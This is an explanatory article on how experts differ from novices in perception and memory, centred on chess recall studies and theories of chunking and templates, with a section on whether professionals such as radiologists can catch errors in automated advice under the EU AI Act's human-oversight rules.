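# How experts differ from novices in perception and memory, and when they can check automated advice

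## What is an expert, and why does it matter whether experts can check machines?

Expertise is skill in a particular field, such as chess, surgery or weather forecasting, well beyond that of most people in the field. Psychologists study it by giving experts and novices (beginners) the same task and comparing what they notice, what they remember and how they decide. Much of the modern work goes back to chess studies that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published in 1946. Researchers have since applied his approach to medicine, music, sport, computer programming and many other occupations.

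A separate body of research concerns people who take advice from machines, such as cockpit warning systems, programs that score loan applicants, and software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans. Often a person has the final say, and their organisation expects them to notice when the machine is wrong. Whether a skilled person can do this is partly a question about expertise, and answering it starts with deciding who counts as skilled.

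### Experience, credentials, reputation and performance

People usually recognise an expert by long experience, formal credentials, or a good reputation among colleagues. These are easy to find out, but none of them measures how well the person does the work. Ericsson and Charness, in *Expert Performance* (1994), instead define expert performance as consistently superior performance on representative tasks, which are standard tests that capture what people in a field do and that a researcher can give to anyone. By this definition, a famous surgeon with thirty years' experience is an expert performer only if their results on such tasks are consistently superior.

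Not everyone defines "expert" so strictly. According to Harris and Eccles (2021), in *An Introduction to the Special Issue*, researchers have argued at length over what the word should mean, and K. Anders Ericsson, the psychologist most closely associated with the field, came to prefer "expert performance". Some researchers instead ask members of a profession to nominate their best colleagues and then study how those colleagues reason. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, see a danger in this, because an "expert" astrologer can reason consistently and even eloquently in a way that has no link to performance.

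Respectable professions have the same problem as astrology. In 1994, Ericsson and Charness cited studies in which financial experts with qualifications, experience and clients picked stocks that did no better, over time, than the market average.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) studied reputation in *Expert Status and Performance*. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, some with decades of experience and some with almost none. Participants briefly described their own training and work. Each then privately rated everyone in the room, themselves included, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about the topic of the meeting. People with more experience tended to get higher ratings. Across the workshops, the correlation between a person's average rating from peers and their years of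 relevant experience ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People also rated themselves much as others rated them, even among strangers who had heard only a minute or so about each other.

Participants then answered five to ten questions with known answers. The ratings did not significantly predict who came closest to the truth in any of the six workshops, either before or after group discussion. The groups had only 13 to 25 people, and in most of them the higher-rated participants came somewhat closer, so the analysis could have missed a modest link. It probably would not have missed a link as strong as the participants clearly expected.

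Credentials were a better guide to skill in a study of wound care. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, showed 30 photographs of leg ulcers to 481 German health professionals and asked whether each wound showed maceration, the swelling and softening of skin after long contact with fluid. Dermatologists and certified wound nurses got 85% right, against 73% for staff without such training. People with more than five years in the job scored 80% and people with less scored 73%, but years of experience had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for qualification, self-confidence and other traits. The analysis treated every year alike, so it could have missed an early gain that later levels off. The correct answers were the unanimous verdicts of wound specialists, which may favour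 staff with credentials if they had learned to look at wounds in the same way.

*The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* (2018) found the reverse pattern among people who grade schisandra fruit, an ingredient in Chinese medicine, by look and feel. Graders with longer careers made better judgements, while education made no detectable difference. What "better" means is a little unclear, because the measure is labelled accuracy in the text but reproducibility in a figure caption, and a grader can make the same mistake consistently. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), participants forecast whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Exploratory analysis found no link between their accuracy and their education, publications or experience.

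A hospital that chose its wound assessors by certificate would get different people from one that chose by length of service, and a herb trader who also chose by certificate might choose badly. Whether experience brings accuracy depends a good deal on the kind of feedback a job provides. Without a test of performance, nobody can tell whether to trust certificates or length of service in a given field.

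### Representative tasks and the Elo rating

Testing performance is hard because people rarely face the same case twice in ordinary work. Different doctors see different patients, so a comparison of their records mixes skill with the luck of the cases. To test chess players, de Groot showed players of different strengths the same unfamiliar position, taken from the middle of a game between masters, and asked each for the best next move. Ericsson and Charness treat this as the model of a representative task. It is short and the same for everybody, and it separates strong players from weak ones because playing chess consists of choosing moves. A comparable task in medicine would be diagnosing a fixed set of scans from patients whose diagnosis later became certain.

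The method requires tasks with a right answer, or at least better and worse ones. There may be no answer that everyone accepts for the grade on a school essay or the length of a prison sentence. A test can also leave out too much of the information available in real work. For example, a test that uses photographs prevents nurses from touching the patient's skin or asking about last week, as they could at the bedside. Ericsson and Charness hold that experiments should determine how closely a task has to resemble real work.

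Chess has a second advantage for researchers: a public record of how strong each player is. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number that rises and falls with a player's results. What matters is the gap between two players. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, the usual formula gives the stronger player an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

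where d is the rating gap. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a gap of 200 points the stronger player expects about 0.76, or 76 points from a hundred games, and with a gap of 400 points about 0.91. After each game the rating moves by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and the expected score. If the multiple is 20, a favourite by 200 points gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat, so beating weak opponents does little for anyone's rating.

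In this system, Ericsson and Charness define an "expert" as a player rated from 2000 to 2199, with the average player at 1600 and a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread around the average) of 200 points. A player rated 2000 would therefore expect to score about 91 points from 100 games against an average player. Few professions have a comparable measure. A radiologist has a licence, a job title and perhaps a reputation, but no rating that falls after a missed tumour.

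### Working memory and long-term memory

Research on expertise relies on the distinction between short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory holds a small amount of material for a few seconds, such as a phone number someone has just read and is about to dial. It overloads quickly, and an interruption can erase its contents. Psychologists use the term working memory when they also mean the mental work a person does on that material, such as adding 47 and 38 in the head. Long-term memory is the lasting store of things such as one's language, the faces of friends, how to ride a bicycle, and the rules of chess. It has no obvious limit in practice, though storing something usually takes time and retrieving it can fail.

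A famous experiment shows how the two can work together. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015), in *Rethinking Expertise*, retell the case of S.F., a man who practised repeating back strings of digits for more than a year and a half and improved from seven digits to almost 80. S.F. knew a great deal about running, and he turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3-5-2 could become a mile in three minutes and fifty-two seconds. He then arranged these groups into larger groups. He used knowledge already in long-term memory to get round the narrow limit of short-term memory. The same process is the starting point for explaining why chess masters remember positions so well.

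### Following a machine and overruling it

Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, is reading a chest scan for signs of a tumour. Software displays a suggestion beside the image, either "tumour suspected" or "nothing found".

Over-reliance means following the machine's advice when it is wrong, as when the software marks harmless scar tissue as a tumour and she reports a tumour. It also includes cases where the software misses a tumour and displays "nothing found", and she moves on to the next patient. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when the software marks a real tumour and she dismisses it as a scar. An override is any final decision that differs from the machine's recommendation, whether it turns out well or badly.

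Automation bias is a tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement or other evidence. If a radiologist agrees with software that wrongly labels a scar as a tumour, that single error does not prove the bias, because she might have made the same mistake without the software. To show the bias, a researcher has to know what the radiologist would have decided alone. The researcher can record the radiologist's verdict before the suggestion appears, or give the same scans to similar radiologists who work without the software.

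A person who catches most of a machine's mistakes can still be right less often than one who accepts all its advice. In an invented example, software is right on 90 of 100 scans, the same rate as the image classifier that Kücking and colleagues tested on their wound photographs. A radiologist who accepts every suggestion gets 90 right. Her colleague overrides 20 suggestions and catches 8 of the software's 10 errors, but the other 12 suggestions he overrides were correct, so he gets only 86 right. Where only two answers are possible, overriding beats accepting everything only if more than half of the overridden suggestions were wrong.

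### The human check in European law

The European Union has written this kind of check into law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places special requirements on "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to July 2026, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to keep in mind that people can come to trust such output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article has no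 matching clause about trusting the output too little.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their bodies, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The AI Act is unusual among statutes in naming a psychological bias, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found that it is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions and that the legislative history does not explain the choice. They also argue that the causes of the bias do not match the Act's division of duties between the companies that build a system and the organisations that use it.

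As of late 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The requirements for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in late July that the amendment was in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

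The radiologist's software would probably belong to the later group. The law firm Taylor Wessing counts the vast majority of AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software, as high-risk. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would keep such devices under the Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements.

Article 14 doesn't specify how many wrong outputs the overseer has to catch. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it. The radiologist may know all about automation bias and have full authority to overrule the software, but she still has to recognise the scar.

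## What do chess masters see and remember that novices do not?

A radiologist can recognise a scar only if she knows what scars look like on a scan, and a chess player depends on similar knowledge of the board. De Groot began to study that knowledge while he was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player. From 1938 to 1943, he asked players to think aloud as they chose moves. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

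In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the English version of his 1946 dissertation, De Groot (1978) reports that he had expected masters to choose better moves and calculate further ahead than weaker players, but found only that they chose better moves. Chase and Simon (1973) write in *Perception in Chess* that masters examined about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer. Masters spent their time on good moves, while weaker players worked through the consequences of bad ones. De Groot's main statistical comparison included only five grandmasters and five players of expert strength, so it could have missed a modest difference in how far ahead they calculated, and it did not include beginners.

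The larger difference appeared in a memory test. De Groot showed players a position for a few seconds, took it away, and asked them to rebuild it about 30 seconds later, according to *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009). Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and scores fell sharply below master level. A player can get some pieces right without remembering the position. De Groot pointed out that setting up the average position from master games places more than 44% of the pieces correctly, or about 11 of 25. This doesn't account for the other dozen pieces that masters placed correctly.

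In the 1890s, the French psychologist Alfred Binet studied chess masters who could play several games at once without seeing a board. He concluded that a master can keep a position in mind because it means something to him. Binet had first assumed something like a photographic memory, but as de Groot retells the story, the players' reports changed his mind. Nearly all stressed that their mental image lacked colour and shape, and one wrote that he knew a piece was a knight or a pawn "without bothering about anything else". A stricter test of Binet's conclusion is to remove the meaning from a position and see whether masters still remember the pieces.

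### Three players, two tasks

William Chase and Herbert Simon, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, ran this test on a master, a Class A player (rated from 1800 to 1999) and a beginner. They took 20 positions from published games between strong players. Ten were from the middle of a game, with about 25 pieces, and ten from the end, with 12 to 15. They made eight more by shuffling the pieces of real positions onto random squares.

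In the copying task, the player copied a position from a board on his left onto an empty board in front of him. He worked as fast as he could, looking back at the position as often as he liked, while a camera recorded him. Chase and Simon assumed that a player picks up one familiar group of pieces per glance, so the pieces he puts down between glances belong together.

In the recall task, the player saw the position for five seconds and then rebuilt what he could from memory. He could not glance back at the position, so Chase and Simon used the time between pieces to judge where one group ended and the next began. During copying, players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces from the same glance, and they averaged about three seconds when they looked back in between. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause of more than two seconds during recall as the start of a new group.

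To check whether pauses and glances marked the same borders between groups of pieces, they looked at how each piece related to the one before it: whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or type. Pieces placed in quick succession usually had several of these relations. Pieces placed on either side of a long pause had few more relations than two pieces picked at random. The pattern of relations within a glance closely matched the pattern across short gaps in recall (a correlation of 0.89) and had little in common with the pattern across long pauses (0.18).

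After one look at a middle-game position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. In endgames, they placed about eight, seven and four. On boards with randomly placed pieces, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master's short-term memory was no larger than anyone else's.

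The master's score of 16 pieces was well below the 23 or 24 in de Groot's study. The master complained that some of the positions looked unreasonable, and that he couldn't get the "sense" of a board in the middle of an exchange of captures. Chase and Simon then tried nine positions from master games with no exchange under way, and the scores rose to 81% for the master, 49% for the Class A player and 33% for the beginner. The master recognised four of the nine, always within a second, but scored only slightly higher on those (83%) than on the other five (79%), so remembering particular games explains little of his advantage.

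### What a chunk is

Chase and Simon called the groups chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. In their theory, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which gives access to the chunk's contents, much as S.F. could remember one running time and recover three or four digits from it. The two-second rule is a fallible way of detecting chunks.

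An invented middle-game position with 22 pieces shows how the grouping works. Players name each square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8, counting from White's side. Castling moves the king towards a corner, usually behind a row of pawns.

| Chunk | Pieces | What holds it together |
|---|---|---|
| White's castled king | King g1, pawns f2, g2 and h2, knight f3 | A very common shelter for the king |
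| White's pawn chain | Pawns c3, d4 and e5 | Each pawn defends the next |
| White's queen and rooks | Rooks d1 and e1, queen e2 | They stand together and defend one another |
| Black's castled king | King g8, rook f8, pawns f7, g7 and h7 | The same kind of shelter on the other side |
| Black's centre | Pawns b7, d5 and e6, knight c6 | One pawn defends the knight, another defends a pawn |
| Black's queen and rook | Queen c7, rook c8 | The rook supports the queen along the column |

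A beginner who memorizes the pieces one at a time has 22 things to remember and soon forgets most of them, while a master who knows these patterns has six. In the recall task, the master might quickly place the five pieces around White's king, pause for more than two seconds, and then place the pawn chain.

The real master's chunks were mostly this ordinary, but they were smaller than the ones in the table. Chase and Simon identified 77 chunks in 14 of his recalled positions, and 60 of them consisted of or contained a pawn chain, a castled king or a cluster of pieces of one colour. In the middle-game positions, his first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4 for the beginner, and his later ones shrank to about two. He also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.3, although Chase and Simon had expected all three players to hold about the same number. They suggested that he might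 have linked chunks into larger wholes, or worked out where some pieces ought to stand.

A single master is weak evidence for a theory, and Gobet and Simon (1998) note in *Expert Chess Memory* that this one was playing little at the time. They also suspected that his chunks looked small because a hand can pick up only a few pieces at once. When they had players rebuild positions with a computer mouse, masters produced much larger chunks. In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson then tested 12 players with both methods. At the computer, masters' chunks contained as many as 15 pieces, and in most cases players recalled no more than three chunks. These results support template theory, which adds larger and more flexible structures to chunk theory.

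Chunk size also depends on how it is measured. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, counted pieces as a chunk if a person placed them consecutively on two separate attempts at the same position. One participant placed the same six pieces consecutively both times. Under the two-second rule, those six pieces counted as three chunks because the participant was slow to place a rook and a king.

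An experiment in which the researchers grouped the pieces themselves gives better evidence that the groups are real. As Gobet and Simon describe it, Frey and Adesman (1976) built up a position over six slides, each shown for two seconds. Players recalled the position better when the slides added pieces chunk by chunk than when they added them column by column. Players even recalled it better from the chunked slides than from seeing the whole position for all 12 seconds.

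### The small advantage on random boards

Masters keep a small advantage when the pieces are placed at random, although many textbooks report that they lose it altogether. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, pooled 13 experiments in which players saw random boards with at least 20 pieces, on average, for no more than ten seconds. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of the 13. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would win that often only about 17 times in 10,000. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, where the master got about two pieces right and the beginner about three.

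Stronger players have only a small advantage on random boards. Those rated 400 Elo points higher recalled roughly one more piece correctly, compared with about five more on real positions. Most of the 13 experiments had too few players to establish such a small difference on their own, which helps explain why the textbooks omitted it.

Gobet and Simon's preferred explanation for why masters remember random boards better is that a shuffled board sometimes contains a familiar pattern by accident, and someone who knows more patterns is more likely to spot it. Knowing the empty board may help too, since masters are better than novices at telling whether a named square, such as e4, is light or dark. The psychologist Neil Charness suggested to Gobet and Simon that masters might just guess more, but then they should also put more pieces on wrong squares. In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments with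 random boards, masters misplaced 2.4 pieces per board on average and Class A players 3.9. This difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that masters guessed more.

The result does not seem to depend on any particular way of shuffling the pieces. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters gave 36 players positions randomised by various methods and still found an effect of skill.

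Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, extended the analysis beyond chess to material such as shuffled lines of computer code and shuffled musical notes. Experts did better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data, the average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. It fell to 0.29 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of studies with weak results to stay unpublished. Music had the highest correlation, at 0.69, probably because several of the studies used only five notes, each with nine possible places, and shuffling can't make such short material very disorderly. The results for sport and for a mixed group of other fields, each based on only three samples, were not statistically significant.

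This modest advantage is probably real. Gobet helped develop the theories that predict it, so he had a stake in the outcome. But researchers have mostly used random material as a control and expected no difference, which gave them little reason to suppress studies that found none.

### Fifty thousand chunks

The usual estimate of how many chunks a master has in memory comes from MAPP, a computer program that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin described in 1973. The program used stored chess patterns to rebuild positions, and it recalled about as large a share of the pieces as a Class A player. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results that a master would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Later writers usually give the figure as 50,000, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows.

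An extrapolation like this can't be precise. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) describes a later program whose recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks it had stored. Going from 5,000 chunks to 50,000 would then improve recall about as much as going from 500 to 5,000. Estimating the number of chunks from recall therefore turns a small error in the recall figure into a large error in the estimate.

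The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 2,500 chunks might be enough. He suggested that a chunk records how pieces relate to one another but not where they stand. One chunk could cover White's king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, the matching Black king on g8, and the same arrangement on the opposite side of the board.

Gobet and Simon tested Holding's idea with mirror images. They showed 25 players positions from obscure master games for five seconds each, some unchanged and some reflected. One reflection swapped the two sides, so that White's arrangement became Black's, which keeps a castled king in familiar surroundings. Another swapped left and right, which moves a king from g1 to b1. In a collection of 10,500 games, only 10% of White's kings stood on the three left-hand columns after 20 moves, while 82% stood on the three right-hand ones. Some positions received both reflections.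 All the reflections kept every relation of attack and defence, so recall should not have changed if the strict version of Holding's idea was right.

| Players | Unchanged, or sides swapped | Left and right swapped, with or without sides |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77% | 63% |
| Experts | 50% | 39% |
| Class A | 35% | 28% |

Swapping the sides alone made no reliable difference. Swapping left and right lowered players' scores by about ten percentage points on average. The score of Gobet and Simon's program, which stored the exact square of every piece, fell by about eleven points. Afterwards, the players gave no sign that they had noticed what kind of change had been made.

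Experiments by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, which Gobet and Simon also describe, are consistent with this. He assembled boards using one quarter from each of four different games, leaving each quarter in its original place, and players remembered them about as well as real positions. When he swapped the quarters of a single position diagonally, recall dropped almost to the level of random boards.

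Location clearly matters, which removes the main support for Holding's low figure, but 50,000 isn't necessarily correct. Masters still recalled 63% of the pieces after a left-right swap, far more than on random boards, so much of what they know still applies when the sides are swapped. Gobet and Simon themselves allow that players may store some patterns in a general form as well as many in a specific one. The evidence supports little more than an order of magnitude, in the tens of thousands.

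### How much masters see at a glance

Recall tests don't show whether masters see more or only remember more of what they see. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) separated the two by tracking eye movements in tasks that required little memory. In the first task, a screen alternated between a chessboard and a copy in which one piece had changed into another of the same colour, with a brief blank in between that made the change hard to notice. Sixteen novices, eight intermediate players and eight experts rated 2200 or more had to find the changing piece, which requires no knowledge of chess.

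The researchers then replaced the pieces with grey blobs, except those inside a circle that followed the participant's gaze. They enlarged the circle if the participant was slower than with the full board in view, and shrank it if the participant was faster. After 12 rounds, they had an estimate of the smallest area each participant needed to work at normal speed, or how much of the board the participant was using at one fixation (a moment when the eyes rest on one spot).

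On positions from real games, experts took in a much larger area of the board than the other participants and found the change faster. When the researchers randomly shuffled the pieces among the same squares, experts no longer took in a larger area. The experiment had only eight experts, so it could have missed a small remaining advantage like the one found in recall.

In a second task, 40 other participants saw a three-by-three board with a black king and one or two possible attackers, and had to decide whether the king was in check. They began each trial looking at the empty centre square. Experts answered without moving their eyes in 15.9% of trials, intermediate players in 2.6% and novices in 1.6%. When experts did move their eyes, they made fewer fixations, and more of those fell between pieces instead of on them. Replacing the usual chess symbols with letters made experts and intermediates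 fixate more often but made no difference to novices. This suggests that the skill comes partly from practice with the usual symbols, because generally sharper vision would have helped as much with letters.

The pattern also appears when players choose moves. Charness, Reingold and colleagues found in *The perceptual aspect of skilled performance in chess* that experts chose better moves than intermediate players and chose them faster. The experts made fewer fixations and moved their eyes further between them, but each fixation lasted about as long as those of intermediate players.

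### Recall and playing strength

Choosing a move is the representative task in chess by Ericsson and Charness's standard, and rebuilding a position is at most a sign of knowledge that helps with that choice. Chase and Simon theorised that recognising a chunk brings plausible moves to a master's mind, both for the position on the board and for each position he imagines as he looks ahead. This would explain how de Groot's masters found better moves without searching further, but a recall score doesn't measure the step from recognising a pattern to thinking of a move.

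Holding and Robert Reynolds challenged the theory in 1982 by testing players rated from 1000 to 2200 on partly random positions. Stronger players recalled no more pieces than weaker ones, but they were better at searching for the best move in the same positions. Gobet and Simon reply that familiar patterns can turn up later, as a player looks ahead, so recall of the starting position does not test the theory. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that good recall of a starting position supports the theory less than it first appears to.

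Counting the pieces players recall also misses part of what strong players know. In a 1991 study by the psychologist Hans Gruber, players could ask questions about a position they had not yet seen. Experts asked how the game had gone so far and what the plans were, while novices asked where individual pieces stood. Yet players remembered Saariluoma's patchwork boards well, even though these had no such history because their quarters came from unrelated games.

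Gong and colleagues found that rated players with larger chunks tended to have higher ratings, but they leave open how such memories could account for large differences in skill. Strong players have usually studied more games than weak ones, and that study could improve recall and play separately. The strongest players also score too close to the maximum on the recall test for it to show differences in their skill. De Groot's masters and grandmasters both replaced nearly all the pieces, although a grandmaster is usually a clear favourite against a master.

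## Why do experts remember better?

Psychologists agree that a chess master remembers a position well because he knows so much about chess, but they disagree about how he uses that knowledge during a five-second look at a board. Chunking theory, template theory and long-term working memory theory each describe what happens in his memory. The constraint attunement hypothesis instead describes the structure of the position and predicts the size of his advantage from it.

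### Chunking theory

In Chase and Simon's theory, a master can hold a chunk's label in short-term memory only after recognising the chunk among the tens of thousands he has stored. The theory explains his speed with a discrimination net, a branching series of simple tests like the keys botanists use to identify plants. One test might check for a white king on g1, and the next for a pawn on g2. Each test takes about 10 milliseconds in the theory (Gobet, 1998, *Expert Memory*), so a dozen would take little more than a tenth of a second.

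In computer versions of the theory, the program runs a pattern through the tests until it reaches a stored chunk. It adds any detail of the pattern that the chunk lacks, or grows a new branch if the two conflict. Learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so a five-second look is too short to learn one. Whatever the master remembers therefore has to fit into short-term memory, which has room for about seven labels.

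If players hold a position as a few labels in short-term memory, a task that fills that memory after the look should make them forget the position. Neil Charness tested this in 1976 by making players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, sometimes while doing a distracting task. Recall fell by only 6% to 8%. Even choosing a move in a different position did little harm. In the same year, Frey and Adesman showed players two positions for eight seconds each, had them count backwards aloud, and only then told them which one to rebuild. The players did almost as well as when they had seen a single position. Gobet reports that players can rebuild four or five boards seen in quick succession with some accuracy, which is hard to explain if they have only seven labels.

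Larger chunks would help because one label could then cover most of a board. But an exact arrangement of 15 pieces rarely comes up twice, so a master would need an enormous stock of such chunks to recognise one in most positions. Simon suggested in 1976 that attaching a chunk to something already in long-term memory might take only a second or two. The theory could then be kept, but without its claim that everything from a brief look stays in short-term memory.

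Some of the original evidence for chunks also turned out not to depend on knowledge of chess. Chase and Simon had treated relations between neighbouring pieces in a chunk, such as sharing a colour or one defending the other, as signs of chess knowledge. Gong and colleagues compared 25 rated players with 25 people who couldn't correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. The non-players' groups had almost as many relations per pair of pieces as the players' groups, 2.66 against 2.81, since anyone can see something like a row of white pawns as a group. A difference appeared only when the researchers counted attack and defence alone, where players averaged 0.47 per pair and non-players 0.23.

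Players start to benefit from real positions early on. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, describes a study in which even beginners handled positions from real games very differently from random ones. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, people who did not know the game formed groups of about the same size on both kinds of board.

### Template theory

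Gobet and Simon developed template theory in the 1990s to keep the idea of chunks while solving the problem of interruptions. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots, which a player can quickly fill with details of the current position.

For example, in the chess opening called the King's Indian Defence, Black usually has a king on g8, a rook on f8, a bishop on g7, a knight on f6, and pawns on d6, f7, g6 and h7. White has pawns on c4, d4 and e4 and a knight on c3. These 12 pieces could form the core of a template. Black's other knight might be on a6, c6 or d7, and one of White's bishops might be on c1, e3 or g5, so the template would have a slot for each. A master who recognises the opening needs to note only which squares those two pieces occupy. The template can also remind him of typical plans, such as an attack by Black on White's king.

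Filling a slot in a template takes about a quarter of a second, so five seconds is long enough to store several new details in long-term memory. One template can then represent a whole board. This explains why an interruption harms recall so little and why masters can remember several boards at once.

A computer program called CHREST implements the theory and learns by scanning positions from masters' games. Its short-term memory holds only three items. It turns a chunk into a template when the chunk has at least five pieces and more than three of its stored variants involve the same square, type of piece or smaller chunk. The program isn't given information about which openings matter, so its templates reflect whatever is common in the games it has scanned. According to Gobet and Waters, templates typically hold about ten pieces, and some hold more than 20.

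CHREST predicts that the strongest players will have a very large advantage on typical positions, where they can use templates. As positions become more random, templates stop matching before small chunks do, so the advantage should drop steeply at first and then level off at a small amount.

### Long-term working memory theory

Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that experts learn to store information temporarily in long-term memory, where other people have to rely on short-term memory. Their theory grew out of research on S.F., the runner who learned to repeat back almost 80 digits. *Skilled Memory and Expertise* (Ericsson, 1988) reports two results that short-term memory can't explain. S.F. heard 200 to 300 digits in a session and could still recall more than 90% of them at the end. Demanding tasks between hearing a list and repeating it also had almost no effect on recall.

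Before each list, S.F. decided how to divide it into groups, and he remembered whether each group came first, in the middle or last within a larger group. To repeat the list, he went through these places in order and used each one to recall its digits. Ericsson and his colleague William Chase called such a prepared set of cues a retrieval structure. With practice, S.F. became much faster at storing digits this way.

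Turning digits into running times was only part of the method. Ericsson and a colleague tested runners on four-digit numbers such as 3526, and even expert runners who coded them as race times could reliably recall only the first two digits. People with exceptional digit memory added other links. For example, S.F. might note that the second of two mile times in a list was faster than the first.

Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise*, says the two theories differ mainly in how new information gets into long-term memory. Template theory relies on stored structures with slots. Long-term working memory theory relies on a learned skill of forming associations and reproducing the right cues later, which can also use familiar chunks. In the latter theory, experts store information in ways that suit what they will need to do with it,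 such as planning moves. Ericsson and a colleague taught a woman with no chess experience to memorise chess positions in 50 hours of training. This helped her put pieces on the right squares but not play chess. Chunking theory is also consistent with this result, since she could have learned patterns without learning which moves go with them.

The theory does not easily explain how quickly chess masters memorise positions. It could mean that a master stores each piece separately on a mental board of 64 squares. Gobet calculates that a master who sees a full board of 32 pieces for five seconds would then have about 160 milliseconds per piece. The other experts that Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item. Masters placed about 70% of the pieces in a 26-piece position correctly after seeing it for one second. The theory could instead mean that masters store whole groups of pieces,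 but then pattern recognition would explain most of their recall, as in chunking and template theory.

Ericsson and Kintsch gave no storage times that would settle which reading is right. Gobet also argued in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory* that they used the term "retrieval structure" for three different types of memory structure. Ericsson and Kintsch replied that direct comparisons between the competing theories were likely to mislead, because the theories had grown out of different findings and researchers used the term for different mechanisms. This may be fair, but if the theories are hard to compare, they are also hard to test against each other.

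### The constraint attunement hypothesis

In 1998, Kim Vicente and J. H. Wang proposed that experts remember material better than novices when it contains constraints relevant to the goal of the activity and the experts pay attention to those constraints. A constraint is anything that narrows down what is possible or likely, such as the chess rule that a bishop moves diagonally. Vicente and Wang wrote, "The more constraint available, the greater the expertise advantage can be." Their theory doesn't describe memory processes.

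To identify the relevant constraints, they drew up an abstraction hierarchy, a set of levels that runs from the purpose of an activity down to its physical parts. Each level gives the reasons for the one below it. Their hierarchy for chess has five levels, shown here for an invented position in which White is attacking Black's king on g8.

| Level | What it covers | In this position |
|---|---|---|
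| Purpose | What the player wants to achieve | White wants to checkmate Black |
| Strategies | The overall plan | White attacks on the side where Black has castled |
| Tactics | Effective ways to carry out the plan | White puts a rook and the queen on the h-column |
| Paths | How the pieces can move | They can advance only if no pawn blocks the column |
| Board | The pieces and squares | Each side has one king and no more than 16 pieces |

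Suppose a master notices the attack but remembers only that the queen was on h5. He can work out that a rook was probably behind it on h1 and that White no longer had a pawn on h2. A beginner who doesn't recognise the plan has many more arrangements to choose from. Shuffling the pieces removes the plan and the tactics, but the number and type of pieces still come from a real game. The hypothesis therefore predicts that masters will have a smaller advantage on shuffled boards, and none if the material has no constraints.

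Vicente and Wang called this a product theory, meaning that it relates the material to the resulting recall without explaining how memory produces it. They thought existing process theories, which try to explain how, worked best for people who practise memorising, such as S.F., for whom recall is an intrinsic part of the skill. Recall is a contrived task for chess players, who don't have to rebuild a board from memory to win. Vicente and Wang argued that process theories had not adequately explained why experts do well at recall tasks they never practise.

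### The exchange in *Psychological Review*

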